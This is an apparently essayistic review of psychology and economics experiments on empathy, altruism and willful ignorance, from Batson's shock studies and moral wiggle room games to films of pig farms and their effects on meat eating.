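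Having to watch still pushed some people into accepting painful shocks, so the prospect of pain had not overwhelmed every other motive. The woman with the neighbour's dog was in a similar position. She would have called a cheap vet even if she could draw a curtain, but an expensive one only if she couldn't. The mild shocks may have been like the cheap vet and the painful shocks like the expensive one. On that reading, concern for Elaine was roughly enough to make the typical sympathetic participant accept some discomfort, but not real pain.

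In a later experiment, reported in *Empathic concern drives costly altruism*, participants made twenty choices between keeping money and reducing another person's shocks, and then watched the outcome. They could keep up to £20 and kept £12.71 on average, with individual totals between £3.80 and £19. Only one participant chose "no shock" more than once, doing so on six of the twenty trials.

These people reported distress at what they saw but still accepted money for letting it happen. Almost all of them gave up some money, which rules out complete indifference. But we can't tell from the amounts alone whether they were paying to spare the other person or to spare themselves the sight.

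### Taking the memory home

The psychologists Martin Hoffman and Harvey Hornstein both objected in 1991 that leaving the room may not end the distress, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy develops this into an alternative explanation of the Elaine results. Perhaps participants who felt little for Elaine expected to forget her soon after they left, while those who felt a lot expected to keep thinking about her. Leaving would then have offered the second group no real escape, so even someone in that group who cared only about her own peace of mind would have taken the shocks.

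If sympathetic people help in order to avoid being troubled by memories of the victim, they should help less when they expect to stop thinking about the victim soon. *Altruism or psychological escape* (Stocks, Lishner and Decker, 2009) tested this in two experiments that varied how much empathy participants felt and how easily they expected to forget the victim. In both experiments, participants with more empathy were more likely to help, even when they expected forgetting to be easy.

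This is close to the imagined test in which our egg buyer could take a pill to forget the hens, and people did rather well on it. But the first experiment also suggested that wanting to escape the thought of suffering is a motive in its own right, so some participants probably helped partly to escape that thought. Stocks and colleagues recommend studying that motive separately.

I would be wrong to call the matter closed on two experiments, and a determined sceptic has some room left.

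The promise that a participant will forget only works if she believes it. Even then, she has to say no first, so she might help in order to avoid feeling bad for the next half-minute. However, *Premature Release of the Prime*, a later account of the debate, mentions research suggesting that physical escape did bring mental escape in the original experiments. If so, the objection was always weaker than it looked.

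### Fear of blame, including one's own

People might also help because refusing looks bad, especially when the victim is someone they obviously ought to feel for. Fultz, Batson and colleagues (1986) tested this by having people read confidential notes in which "Janet Arnold", a lonely first-year student, said she was hoping to find a friend. They asked some readers to imagine how Janet felt and others to stay objective and focus on her writing technique. Readers then had an unexpected chance to volunteer to spend time with her.

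The researchers made refusal as private as they could for half of the readers. The notes came in a sealed envelope, nobody else would read them, and Janet would never learn that anyone had asked the readers to help. The other half knew that both Janet and the experimenter would find out what they decided. Readers who felt more empathy offered more time in both groups, so fear of what others would think can't have been their only reason.

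A newer attempt to repeat this had less clear results. McCauley, McAuliffe and McCullough (2024), in *Does empathy promote helping by activating altruistic motivation*, ran a preregistered replication with 280 undergraduates, publishing their predictions and methods beforehand. Neither the instruction to imagine Janet's feelings nor the lack of privacy significantly changed how much help people offered. People who reported more empathy did offer more help, and McCauley and colleagues call the replication partially successful. This correlation is weaker evidence than the original result, because kind people may feel more sympathy and offer more help without the sympathy causing the help.

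Guilt is harder to remove than an audience, because people can feel it when nobody is watching. Batson's group looked for situations in which participants could refuse to help without blaming themselves. Batson and Shaw describe one in which participants could volunteer to take a victim's shocks but first had to pass a qualifying test. Some were told that most students passed, and others that most failed. People have little reason to feel guilty about failing a test that most people fail, so participants who only wanted a clear conscience could volunteer and then not try hard. Participants with little empathy did worse on the test when they believed it was difficult. Those with a lot of empathy did better, which makes sense if they were trying to spare the victim the shocks.

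Another of these experiments bears on warm glow, the satisfaction of having helped. Participants expected a free and safe chance to save someone from shocks, but half of them then learned that they wouldn't get it. Some of the victims, by luck, no longer faced shocks. If people help for the warm glow, losing the chance should have disappointed them. But among participants who felt a lot of empathy, mood improved whenever the victim was safe, whether or not they had helped, and improved less when the shocks were still to come.

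Participants might still help to avoid divine punishment, since none of these precautions hides anything from God. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that no one has systematically tested this possibility. For it to explain the results, participants would also have to believe that God punishes people more severely for abandoning those they pity. Comparing believers with atheists would be interesting, although atheists can also feel guilty about not helping Janet.

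### Elaine as part of oneself

The psychologist Robert Cialdini and his colleagues accepted that sympathetic people help but disputed the reason. In *Reinterpreting the Empathy–Altruism Relationship* (1997), they argued that the conditions that produce empathy also make people feel at one with the person in need. On this view, someone who sees part of themselves in Elaine spares her partly for their own sake.

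They measured this "oneness" with two questions. Participants picked one of seven pairs of circles, which overlapped to different degrees, to represent their relationship with the other person. They also rated how far they would use the word "we" to describe the two of them. In three studies, empathic concern no longer predicted willingness to help once the analysis took oneness into account.

It isn't clear what people mean when they choose two circles that overlap a lot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes being *similar* to a person from being *the same* person. A woman who gives money to her twin isn't looking after herself in the way she is when she saves for her own old age, however alike the twins are. To show that helping Elaine was selfish, researchers would need evidence that participants believed they were Elaine, which would be a delusion. Batson and his colleagues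 also criticised the methods of the three studies. They ran two experiments that avoided those problems and found that empathy did affect helping.

*Empathy, Altruism, and Group Identification* proposes a more believable version, in which people come to see the sufferer as a fellow member of a group. That would explain why shared values and interests mattered so much in the Elaine experiment. It wouldn't make the helpers selfish, but their concern would depend on who was suffering and might never extend to hens or strangers abroad.

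### Larger samples

Most of these experiments used a few dozen students, and other researchers have failed to reproduce many psychology findings from samples that small. *Digital Altruists* (McAuliffe and colleagues, 2018) reports a preregistered online study of 680 people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites it as reassuring evidence that empathy and helping go together.

Participants in the study read an instruction to imagine the feelings of a person in distress, an instruction to stay objective, or no instruction. They then learned about the person and had a chance to send support. Those who felt more empathic concern wrote better supportive messages, and neither their own distress nor a sense of oneness explained this. But the study didn't vary how easily participants could escape, so it tested something narrower than the dispute over Elaine. McCauley and colleagues didn't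 vary it either, and the escape result still rests on the older and smaller experiments.

Surprisingly, the 2018 study found that telling people to imagine the other person's feelings didn't clearly increase their concern, whereas telling them to stay objective reduced it. McAuliffe, Carter and Berhane (2020), in *Is Empathy the Default Response to Suffering?*, found the same when they combined the results of many experiments. The "high empathy" readers in Batson's earlier work may therefore have felt roughly what people ordinarily feel when they attend to someone's distress, while his "low empathy" readers may have been holding back because a researcher told them to. If so, the sympathetic reaction is more ordinary than the phrase "induced empathy" suggests.

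Empathy may also need somebody in distress to trigger it. Lönnqvist and Walkowitz (2018), in *Experimentally Induced Empathy does not Affect Monetarily Incentivized Dictator Game Behavior*, found that empathy had no effect on how people shared money in a dictator game, where one player decides how much to give another. The other player usually has no special need for the money, so this null result is better evidence about generosity than about responses to suffering.

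### Leaving before it starts

Everyone who took Elaine's place had already watched her flinch. She was one student with a name, a face and a childhood story, and she was in trouble at that moment. The escape experiments support the idea that concern for such a person can last after she is out of sight. They did not test whether people would have felt that concern without ever seeing her, because every participant saw her.

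Batson's own theory suggests that it would usually be weaker. Batson and Shaw think that empathy begins when someone notices another person's need and takes that person's perspective, and that it grows with attachment, which typically comes from personal contact. People can extend an attachment to others by noticing similarities, much as Mencius hoped the king would, but these attachments are generally weaker. However, Batson (2009) wrote that his hypothesis about empathy "makes no claim about being the only source of altruistic motivation", so a person could in principle care about suffering she has never felt anything about.

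Outside the laboratory, people can also leave much earlier. Elaine's observers had no say in whether to watch the first two trials. When people do have a say, they often prefer not to start. Ferguson and Inzlicht (2022), in *Reliability of the empathy selection task*, describe a task that offers people a choice between empathising and doing something else, and report that they tend to choose the something else. (Declining information before making a choice is a related habit.)

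In *Avoiding the Ask* (2017), James Andreoni, Justin Rao and Hannah Trachtman observed shoppers avoiding requests to donate. Just before Christmas, they stationed Salvation Army bell ringers at one or both of a supermarket's main entrances. When only one entrance had a bell ringer, shoppers could use the other. Some bell ringers stayed silent and others said "please give". The spoken request greatly increased donations, but about a third of the shoppers who would otherwise have passed the bell ringer used another door to avoid being asked.

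Shoppers walked round the building to avoid two words, though they could have ignored the request for free. Andreoni and his colleagues suggest that people avoid a direct appeal because they know it will stir their empathy and make them give. Embarrassment at refusing could also explain the behavior. Either way, the shoppers were avoiding a request rather than the sight of suffering, since a healthy volunteer with a bell looks the same whether or not she speaks. Some of them may also have given already, or preferred another charity.

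Stefano DellaVigna, John List and Ulrike Malmendier came closer to an escape experiment in *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving* (2012). Their fundraisers went door to door, and some households found a flyer on the doorknob beforehand announcing the time of the visit. People could then arrange to be home if they were eager to give, or out if they dreaded the visit. The flyer reduced the share of households that opened the door by 9% to 25%. When it included a "do not disturb" box to tick, giving fell by 28% to 42%.

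Those lost donations seem to be money people would have given to get a stranger off the doorstep. DellaVigna and his colleagues estimate that saying no to the fundraiser was as unpleasant as losing $3.80 when the charity was in the same state, and $1.40 when it was elsewhere. If people only disliked disappointing the person in front of them, the charity's location probably shouldn't have mattered, though they may have found it easier to justify refusing a charity they had never heard of.

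More than half of the giving remained when people could tick a box to avoid the visit, and the drop was concentrated among gifts of less than ten dollars. People who gave larger sums mostly kept giving. They were a small minority, however, and most households gave nothing, with or without a flyer.

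## Giving people the choice not to know

The shoppers who walked round the supermarket already knew what the bell ringer wanted. People can also avoid finding out that anyone needs something from them. *Willful ignorance* means declining information about how one's choices affect others when that information is free or easy to get. Our egg buyer would show it if she turned down an offer to learn how the hens live.

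Her refusal would be hard to interpret, because she may care too little about hens to be interested in the answer, or enough that knowing it would spoil her breakfast.

### The moral wiggle room game

Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang devised the standard experiment in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007). One participant chooses between option A, which pays her 6 dollars, and option B, which pays her 5. Her choice also determines whether a second participant gets 1 dollar or 5. She can see her own payments but not the other person's, which depend on which of two situations they are in:

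| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Their interests conflict | 6 for her, 1 for the other | 5 for her, 5 for the other |
| Their interests agree | 6 for her, 5 for the other | 5 for her, 1 for the other |

The two situations are equally likely, and she can find out which one she is in by clicking a button, at no cost.

A participant who would give up a dollar so that the other person gets four more should click. If their interests conflict, she can choose B, and if they align, she can take the 6 dollars with a clear conscience. Without clicking, she only knows that A and B both give the other person 3 dollars on average, so choosing B would cost her a dollar for no expected benefit to anyone. Ignorance therefore makes a good excuse, because taking the 6 dollars is reasonable once she has decided not to click.

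*Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) describes the original experiment, in which 44% of participants chose without clicking. In a comparison group, participants could see from the start that their interests conflicted with the other person's, and about three-quarters of them gave up the dollar. When the same conflict existed but participants had to click to see it, fewer than four in ten did so. Many people were apparently fair only when they couldn't avoid knowing which choice was fair.

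A year earlier, in *What You Don't Know Won't Hurt Me* (2006), Dana, Daylian Cain and Robyn Dawes studied the recipient's ignorance instead. Participants had 10 dollars to divide with a stranger however they liked. Before the stranger heard about the money, participants could choose to take 9 dollars and leave. The stranger would then get nothing and never learn that there had been any money to share.

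About a third of them left. They could have stayed and kept all 10 dollars, or kept 9 and given the stranger one, so they were paying a dollar only to keep the stranger from finding out. When the stranger wasn't going to find out anyway, almost nobody paid to leave. Unlike Elaine's observers, who had somebody's pain to get away from, these participants were escaping only what another person might expect of them.

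Nobody suffers in either game. The games show how people act when a few dollars for a stranger are at stake, and people may respond differently to an animal in pain.

### Excuses, indifference and inattention

*Ignorance by Choice* (2023), by the psychologist Linh Vu and her colleagues, combined many such experiments, covering 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants. About 40% of participants avoided information they could easily have had. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when participants could choose whether to know than when the experimenters gave them the information.

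We can use these two figures to estimate how many of the avoiders cared. Out of 100 people, 60 look, and they presumably act as they would have if somebody had told them. The 15.6 missing altruistic choices must then come from the 40 who don't look. So about 39% of the avoiders (15.6 ÷ 40) would have been generous if they had known, and the other 61% would mostly have kept the money anyway. The estimate is rough because the pooled experiments differ in design, but it suggests that only some avoiders are indifferent.

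Some of the 39% may have been looking for an excuse, but others may just have missed the button. If people miss it through carelessness unrelated to their generosity, then those who do look should be no more generous than people who get the information without asking. Vu and her colleagues found that those who looked were somewhat more generous. They describe the evidence as consistent with people seeking excuses to keep thinking well of themselves. But a mixture of people who don't care and people who aren't paying attention could produce the same pattern.

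Grossman and Hua think inattention, limited memory and short-sighted reasoning may explain a sizable part of the ignorance. They also show that 45% of 3,332 participants across 14 studies of the game stayed ignorant, with rates in individual studies ranging from 16% to 73%.

Some of this variation comes from the layout of the experiment. In a 2014 study, Zachary Grossman found that participants were most likely to stay ignorant of the payoffs when they could do so by doing nothing, less likely when they had to choose whether to see them, and least likely when the payoffs appeared unless they declined to see them. In a later experiment, he and his colleagues asked people whether they wanted to look on one screen and how to divide the money on the next. This substantially reduced ignorance, although separate screens had made almost no difference in the 2014 study. Small changes to the wording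 of the question have also had large effects, and several studies, including some with Norwegian participants, have found no effect.

Rearranging a screen can change many people's choices, so most of them can't have felt very strongly about staying ignorant. But laziness wasn't the only reason, because participants readily clicked past the same default when knowing the answer wouldn't take away an excuse. In some experiments people stayed ignorant even when it cost them money, which neither indifference nor inattention explains very well.

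### Paying to keep an envelope shut

In *The (In)Elasticity of Moral Ignorance* (Serra-Garcia and Szech, 2019), participants chose between $2.50 for themselves and an envelope that was equally likely to contain a $10 donation to a malaria charity or nothing. They could open the envelope before deciding.

Serra-Garcia and Szech explain with a simple model why someone might pay to keep it shut. Let *v* be what the donation is worth to her in dollars. Taking the 2.50 after finding the donation makes her feel bad, so the money is then worth only β × 2.50 to her, where β (the Greek letter beta) is less than 1. If *v* is below 5 dollars and she isn't bothered by risk, the two options are worth

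2.50 if she leaves the envelope shut and takes the money

½ × 2.50 + ½ × (the larger of *v* and β × 2.50) if she opens it

Suppose β is 0.6, so that taking the money after seeing the donation feels like getting only $1.50. A woman who values the donation at $2 would make it if she found it in the envelope, since $2 is more than $1.50. Opening the envelope is worth $2.25 to her and leaving it shut is worth $2.50, so she would pay up to 25 cents not to know. A man who doesn't care about malaria at all would take the money either way, but he would feel bad about it if he had seen the donation. Opening the envelope is therefore worth only $2 to him, and he would pay up to 50 cents not to know.

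Neither of them would pay anything without the bad feeling (when β is 1). With it, the man who cares nothing for the victims pays the most in this model. So paying for ignorance is a sign that a person would feel uncomfortable refusing to help, but not that they value the help itself.

The experiments, with 1,304 participants in all, largely matched the model's predictions. On average, people paid to keep the envelope shut, but when it might contain money for themselves instead of the charity, most paid to open it. The desire for ignorance was often weak, though, and a small payment for opening the envelope cut ignorance by more than half.

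Serra-Garcia and Szech also told some participants that most people thought it right to look, or wrong to take the money without looking. These messages made people who opened the envelope more generous, but hardly affected how many opened it. That makes sense if a stronger sense of duty also makes refusing more uncomfortable. Vu suspects that moralistic appeals lead people to avoid information by threatening their self-image, though she says this needs more systematic testing.

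About a week later, the researchers invited the same people to an apparently unrelated study. It paid them for correct answers to questions about dairy farming, and they could watch an informative video first. Those who had avoided looking in the envelope also tended to avoid the video, although it could have helped them earn money.

### A blank page and a picture of a sow

Bell, Norwood and Lusk (2017), in *Are consumers wilfully ignorant about animal welfare?*, surveyed 1,000 people in Oklahoma about pig farming. Between 24% and 44% said they did not want to know how farmers raised pigs, depending on whether people had to agree or disagree with a statement to say so. Everyone then chose to look at either a picture of how a typical farm houses pregnant sows or a blank page. About a third chose the blank page.

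They weren't choosing the blank page to save time, since some of them had to look at it for 10 or 20 seconds and the wait made no difference to how many chose it. Bell and colleagues assume that people generally prefer a picture to a blank page, and conclude that those who chose the blank page expected to see a pig in bad conditions. If so, these people already had some idea of how sows live, and were avoiding seeing it, or perhaps becoming certain of it, more than they were avoiding the basic fact.

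In the survey, a large majority of the people who didn't want to know said that they trusted farmers or had more important things to think about. Only about a third said that knowing might make them feel guilty about their food. Trust would explain a lack of interest in the picture, but not a preference for a blank page, because someone who trusts farmers should expect to see a comfortable sow.

People who did want to know explained others' avoidance differently, mostly attributing it to guilt. Bell and colleagues conclude that guilt probably motivates between one-third and two-thirds of the avoiders. The upper figure comes from guesses about other people's motives, so it has the same weakness as Lusk and Norwood's indirect questions.

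The Dutch researchers Marleen Onwezen and Cor van der Weele tried to separate people who don't care about the problems with meat from people who avoid thinking about them. They surveyed more than 3,200 people about either chicken farming or the use of antibiotics in meat production. According to Faunalytics' *Meat Eating And Strategic Ignorance*, they found four groups. "Struggling" consumers felt bad about meat and were unwilling to ignore its problems. "Coping" consumers felt less bad, but accepted responsibility and were unwilling to look away. "Indifferent" consumers felt little, accepted no responsibility and had no wish to learn more. "Strategically ignorant" consumers also felt little and were willing to ignore the problems, but agreed that people who eat meat are responsible for them. Bell and colleagues put the share who admitted to ignoring information at about 27%.

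The indifferent and the strategically ignorant therefore differ mainly in whether they accept responsibility. Both groups report feeling fairly calm, as we should expect if ignoring the problem works. But this means we can't tell from their feelings which of them would be upset by the facts, and someone would have to show them the facts to find out.

### Clever pigs and clever dogs

If people avoid facts about farm animals because they are squeamish, or because animals bore them, we would expect them to avoid similar facts about pets too. Leach, Piazza and colleagues (2022), in *Unpalatable truths*, compared avoidance of the two kinds of facts in five studies of British and American meat eaters. They measured how committed each person was to eating meat, using statements such as "I don't want to eat meals without meat."

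In the first study, people more committed to eating meat were more likely to say they would rather not know about farm animals' capacity to think, feel and suffer. The correlation was 0.26, so commitment accounted for about 7% of the variation in their answers. In the next two studies, 429 people rated their interest in articles about animal intelligence. Committed meat eaters were less interested than others in articles about intelligent pigs, which made eating pigs harder to justify, but no less interested in articles about intelligent dogs or unintelligent pigs.

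The last two studies recorded what people did. While 707 participants browsed a website, windows popped up with facts about the minds of either farm animals or pets. The more committed people were to meat, the faster they closed the windows about farm animals, but commitment made no difference for the windows about pets. Commitment also didn't clearly affect whether people clicked a link to find out more, though so few clicked any link that a difference would have been hard to detect.

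The effects were small, and even the committed meat eaters were not all hostile to the information. On average, participants were more interested in intelligent pigs than in unintelligent ones. Leach and colleagues only measured people's existing commitment to eating meat, so they can't show that wanting to eat meat causes the avoidance. People who have avoided such facts for years may be more committed to meat as a result.

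Bénédicte Droz and colleagues (2025) asked the causal question directly in *Appetite for Ignorance* and found mixed results. Grossman and Hua note that the study shows how much the conclusions in this area can depend on design details.

### Five minutes in a pig farm

An experiment by the economists Raphael Epperson and Andreas Gerster is more informative because they found out who wanted to avoid the facts, showed the facts to some of those people anyway, and then recorded what they ate. The fullest account is in Epperson's *Essays in Behavioral and Experimental Economics* (2021).

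The participants were 330 students at the universities of Bonn and Mannheim. Each first watched a five-minute tour of the German central bank on a virtual reality headset. They could then watch the tour again or watch a five-minute film shot inside pig farms, which showed scenes from a pig's life between birth and slaughter, narrated from the pig's point of view. The scenes came from a film by the campaign group Animal Equality. Both options took the same time and used the same headset, so students couldn't save time by avoiding the pig film and didn't have to choose it to use the headset.

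Each student made this choice at eleven different prices, ranging from earning 8 euros for watching the pigs to earning 8 euros for watching the bank again. The computer then picked one of the prices at random and carried out the student's choice at that price, so students had no reason to misreport what they wanted.

The random price also meant that some students saw a film they would have preferred to avoid. For example, a student who would watch the pigs only for 6 euros or more would see them if the computer drew the 8-euro payment, which had a 27.5% chance, and would otherwise see the bank. Among students with the same reluctance, chance alone decided who saw the pigs. Epperson could therefore estimate how the film affected people who didn't want to see it, which isn't possible in a study of volunteers.

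When neither film paid extra, about 30% of the students chose to watch the film of the bank again instead of the one of the pigs. Students who ate more meat were more reluctant to see the pigs. But paying students just 50 cents to watch the pigs halved the number of refusals. Willingness to learn was just as weak, since the share who chose the pigs fell from 70% to 35% when it meant giving up 50 cents.

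At the end of the session, students chose a voucher for a canteen meal with or without meat, and had a 50% chance of winning it. Without the pig film, about 43% would have chosen meat. Seeing the film reduced that share by about 12 percentage points.

Some students might have picked the vegetarian voucher because they guessed what the experiment was about. Guessing is less likely to explain their lunch purchases over the following days, which Epperson and Gerster tracked through payment cards. The records cover 9,634 meals before and after the experiment. After the film, students' meals shifted away from meat by 6 to 9 percentage points. Most of the shift happened in the first few days, and after about a week the effect was indistinguishable from zero.

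The students who would have avoided the film if it had been free seem to have responded to it most:

| | Chose the meat voucher without the film | Chose it after the film |
|---|---|---|
| Would rather not see it | 53% | 30% |
| Willing to see it | 39% | 32% |

These percentages are estimates that allow for how often the students usually ate meat. The fall was 23 points among the reluctant students and 7 points among the willing ones, and the smaller fall can't be distinguished from no effect. The difference between the groups is less certain. If the film affected both groups equally, a gap this large would still turn up by chance about 12% of the time, and the canteen records show no clear difference. The pandemic stopped the experiment well short of the 500 students that Epperson and Gerster had planned.

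The version they published in 2026, *Willful Ignorance and Moral Behavior*, draws a firmer conclusion. It describes people who prefer to avoid free evidence as "particularly responsive to it" and reports that their response vanishes within two weeks. The AEA RCT Registry, where economists record their experiments, lists 3 March 2020 as the end of the intervention, the same date as the last session in the earlier version. So the firmer conclusion probably comes from further analysis rather than from more students.

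Making such films available probably won't achieve much on its own. Epperson values the five minutes of a student's time at about 1 euro, and only about a fifth of the students would give up that much to watch. He therefore estimates that free access would reduce the share of all students choosing meat vouchers by only about 2 percentage points. Compensating students for their time would increase that reduction to 5 points, and paying them another 50 cents would increase it to 10, because many of the reluctant students would then watch too.

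### Does looking away show concern?

There is a good argument that the students who avoided the pig film did care about pigs. A student who felt nothing for pigs would probably have chosen the film for variety, since the alternative was to sit through the bank tour a second time, which most students had already said would be neither informative nor entertaining. She would also have had no reason to change her lunch after seeing the film. But the reluctant students who saw it changed their lunch choices a great deal, and ended up choosing meat about as often as the students who had been willing to watch. They seem to have had much the same values as the other students once they were paying attention.

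Squeamishness doesn't seem to fully explain their choices. A squeamish person would avoid a film that ends in a slaughterhouse, and might go off meat for a few days after seeing it. But students cut back on fish about as much as on meat from land animals, which disgust at pork would not predict. The facts in Leach's studies, such as that pigs are clever, were also not gory, so people who avoided reading them must have had another reason.

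The opposing argument is that a person who wanted less suffering would want to know about it. Free information can't make her worse at reducing suffering, because she can ignore whatever isn't useful. So if she turns it down, she must be protecting something besides the animals. Sunstein (2025), in *Deliberate Ignorance and Animal Welfare*, argues that people avoid learning about animal suffering because they expect it to demand unwelcome changes in their behavior, and to make them sad, angry or guilty. Sadness is at least about the animals, but guilt is about her own part in what happens to them, and she can avoid feeling it without helping them.

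This argument doesn't apply to everyone who looks away. A vegetarian who has already seen such films learns nothing from another one. A person who believes she can't change anything may reasonably see no point in being miserable about it. Grossman and Hua mention experiments in which a few people chose not to find out how much they could gain from being selfish, in order to be generous. But in Epperson's experiment the students who ate the most meat, and so had the most to change, were the most reluctant to watch.

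The envelope experiments and the people who paid to leave the dictator game fit the conscience reading best. In both cases people gave up money, without benefiting anyone else, to keep themselves or someone else from knowing something awkward. The large response of the reluctant students fits the concern reading better, but it doesn't rule out conscience. A student who has just seen a slaughterhouse may choose the vegetarian meal to spare pigs, or because she couldn't enjoy the pork without feeling guilty.

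It is harder to tell whether the return to meat after a week or two points to concern or guilt. The pigs' living conditions had not changed, so anyone who had changed their lunch for the pigs' sake still had the same reason to do so. Guilt, on the other hand, fades as the images do. But people also forget things they care about, and habits are strong. The published version reports that the reluctant students' response disappeared too, so whether the film made them feel concern or guilt, the feeling did not keep them off meat for long.

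The two kinds of experiment also differ in how serious the harm was and how much people could do about it. In the wiggle room game, knowing the facts would have let people help, but the other person was only a few dollars short. In the pig experiment, the suffering was serious, but a student who knew about it could do little to reduce it, since one person's lunches hardly affect a pig farm.

A better test would combine serious suffering with useful information, and let people help without having to know the details. Suppose each student gets 5 euros and learns that one of two pig farms has much worse conditions than the other, but not which one. She can watch a film of both farms and then decide whether to give her money to improve the worse one. Or she can skip the film and either keep the money or give it to a vet, who will spend it on the worse farm and never tell her what he found. Someone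 who wants the pigs to suffer less but can't bear the details should choose the vet, though so might someone who just likes giving. Someone who avoids the details because they would oblige her to help has no reason to choose the vet, since she would still give up the 5 euros.

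## Showing people suffering that is usually hidden

The journalist Michael Pollan has argued that industrial animal farming would end if the farms had glass walls, "for who could stand the sight?" Animal charities publish undercover films in the hope that people who see inside the farms will turn against them.

If people want less suffering but didn't know the facts, learning them should change their behaviour permanently, since the facts stay true. If people are only reacting to the sight, they should change back as the image fades. The response of Epperson and Gerster's students to a film of pig farms vanished within two weeks, which fits the second prediction. But a film supplies the facts and the sight together, so we can't tell which the students responded to. A good test would also give some people the facts without the pictures, and record what they do over weeks or months.

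### An undercover video and one euro

In a 2024 study, Romain Espinosa, Sylvie Borau and Nicolas Treich showed about half of 3,310 French participants an 88-second film of sows in crates on a pig farm and someone killing piglets by hitting them against a hard surface. The campaign group L214 had made the film, but its name did not appear. All participants then received an extra euro and decided how much of it to give to each of seven animal causes, knowing that only one of the seven decisions would count.

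People who had not seen the film gave 16.4% of the euro on average, and people who had just seen it gave 20.2%, a difference of about four cents. The increase is unlikely to be due to chance (the 95% confidence interval is 1.7 to 5.9 percentage points). The researchers also asked fifty L214 activists to predict the increase, and their median guess was 28 percentage points.

The experiment also tested whether viewers gave because they were upset. Some participants spent about five minutes answering questions about trains and planes before reporting their feelings and donating. Viewers' negative emotions scored 66 out of 100 straight after the film and 32 after the questions, not far above the score of 26 for people who hadn't seen the film. Their donations fell only slightly, from 20.2% to 19.1%.

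We can use these figures to estimate how much of the film's effect on donations depended on emotion. The delay removed 34 of the 40 points that the film had added to the emotion score, or about 84%, and donations fell by 1.1 points. Removing all of the added emotion should therefore reduce donations by about 1.1 ÷ 0.84, or 1.3 points, which is a third of the film's effect. This estimate is so imprecise that the true share could be anywhere from none to nearly all of the effect.

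This is some evidence against the idea that viewers were paying mainly to relieve their immediate distress. But the researchers measured only basic emotions such as anger and sadness, and guilt may last longer. Five minutes is also very little time for an image to fade.

Donations rose by 10 points for a petition to ban intensive farming and by 7 points for a group that helps farmers treat animals better, but hardly at all for a charity that rehomes abandoned pets. Viewers who only wanted to feel good about giving could have donated to the pet charity, so at least some viewers seem to have wanted something done about farms.

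The film didn't make people say they cared more about animals. Average stated moral concern was above 6 on a seven-point scale in every group, including the group that had seen nothing, whose members still kept most of the euro.

The researchers warned everyone at the start that they might see explicit images, and anyone could leave, so the people most determined not to look may be missing from the results. That could matter because Epperson's reluctant students seem to have responded to the pig film at least as much as the willing ones.

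### Intentions and dinners

*Effectiveness of a Theory-Informed Documentary to Reduce Consumption of Meat* (Mathur, Peacock and colleagues, 2021) followed people for longer. The researchers showed about half of 649 Americans *Good For Us*, a 20-minute documentary that argues for plant-based eating and includes graphic footage from farms and slaughterhouses. The others watched a talk about shame. Twelve days later, the researchers invited everyone to a seemingly unrelated survey about what they had eaten in the past week. It included questions about sweetened drinks and refined grains to disguise its purpose.

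The people who had seen the documentary reported eating only a third of an ounce less meat, dairy and eggs a week than the others. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 6 ounces less to 5 ounces more.

In a second study, with 300 people, the researchers asked participants straight after the film how they expected their eating to change over the next week. This time 68% of those who had seen the documentary expected to cut back, compared with 20% of those who had seen the talk. In a third study, the researchers recruited people interested in nutrition research and added pledges and reminder emails. Although 60% of the documentary's viewers pledged to reduce or give up at least one animal product, the researchers again found no clear difference in what people reported eating two weeks later. However, only a third of the 665 participants answered the two-week survey.

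Viewers may have meant to eat less and failed, or they may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. To check for the second possibility, Mathur and colleagues also asked people who had just watched the film what they had eaten in the week *before* it. The film couldn't have changed those meals, so if viewers reported eating less than the others, they were probably underreporting. They did report eating about 4 ounces less, but a difference that size could easily have been chance.

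The trial can't show that a change faded, because nobody measured what people ate in the first few days. The survey on day twelve covered only the previous seven days, so it would have missed any change that was over by day five. Epperson's students made most of their change within a few days, so the two results may well be consistent.

The documentary also combined animal welfare with health and the environment, so its failure doesn't specifically show a lack of concern for animals. The researchers probably didn't want this result, since one of them worked for the research arm of The Humane League, the charity that made the film.

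Reliance on stated intentions is also the weak point of a British experiment with 421 meat eaters, summarised in Faunalytics' *How Pig Images Affect Willingness To Reduce Pork Consumption*. Participants saw a pork chop on its own, beside a person petting a pig, or beside a person stunning a pig for slaughter. On a seven-point scale, feelings such as compassion and sadness for the pig averaged 2.88, 3.99 and 4.82 respectively. Guilt and shame also rose, but sympathy for the pig and anger at the person were each better predictors of people's willingness to change how much pork they ate.

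That is mildly encouraging for the view that people respond to the pig's suffering and not just to their own discomfort. But once the researchers allowed for these emotions, people who had seen the stunning were also *more* inclined to justify eating pork. And how much people liked eating meat predicted their willingness to change far better than which picture they had seen. (Espinosa and his colleagues found the opposite effect on justifications, which fell slightly after their film and then returned almost to normal within minutes.)

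### Argument with and without pictures

A class can give people facts and arguments about suffering while showing them little of it. *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020) reports a study of 1,332 students in introductory philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside. Some discussion groups read an article by the philosopher James Rachels, who argues that enjoying meat does not justify the suffering of factory-farmed animals, and then debated it for fifty minutes. They could also watch an eleven-minute film with footage from farms. The other groups read and discussed an article about giving to charity.

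The researchers disagreed about what would happen. Peter Singer, famous for his arguments against eating animals, and Bradford Cokelet expected the students to buy less meat. Eric Schwitzgebel expected no detectable effect. He had earlier found that philosophy professors were much more likely than other professors to call eating meat wrong, but reported eating it about as often.

Schwitzgebel was wrong about the students. The researchers obtained campus restaurant receipts for 495 of them. Among purchases of at least $4.99, a cut-off meant to exclude small snacks and drinks, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the groups that discussed meat and stayed at 52% in the charity groups. Students didn't know that anyone would look at their receipts, so they can't have been trying to impress the researchers. Hardly any of them became vegetarian, but many seem to have bought a little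 less meat.

The change showed no sign of fading. The share was 47% in the first two weeks after the discussion and 45% over the whole period after it, which was several weeks for most students. But there were too few purchases to rule out that the change weakened modestly.

These results call for some caution because the researchers could not assign all students at random, and the teaching assistants who led the discussions about meat were all vegetarians. A separate test with ten-dollar vouchers for a campus restaurant found no difference. In both groups, 10% of the students who used the voucher bought a meal without meat, though only a third of students used it. The researchers also can't tell from the receipts whether a student who skipped meat at lunch ate it at home instead.

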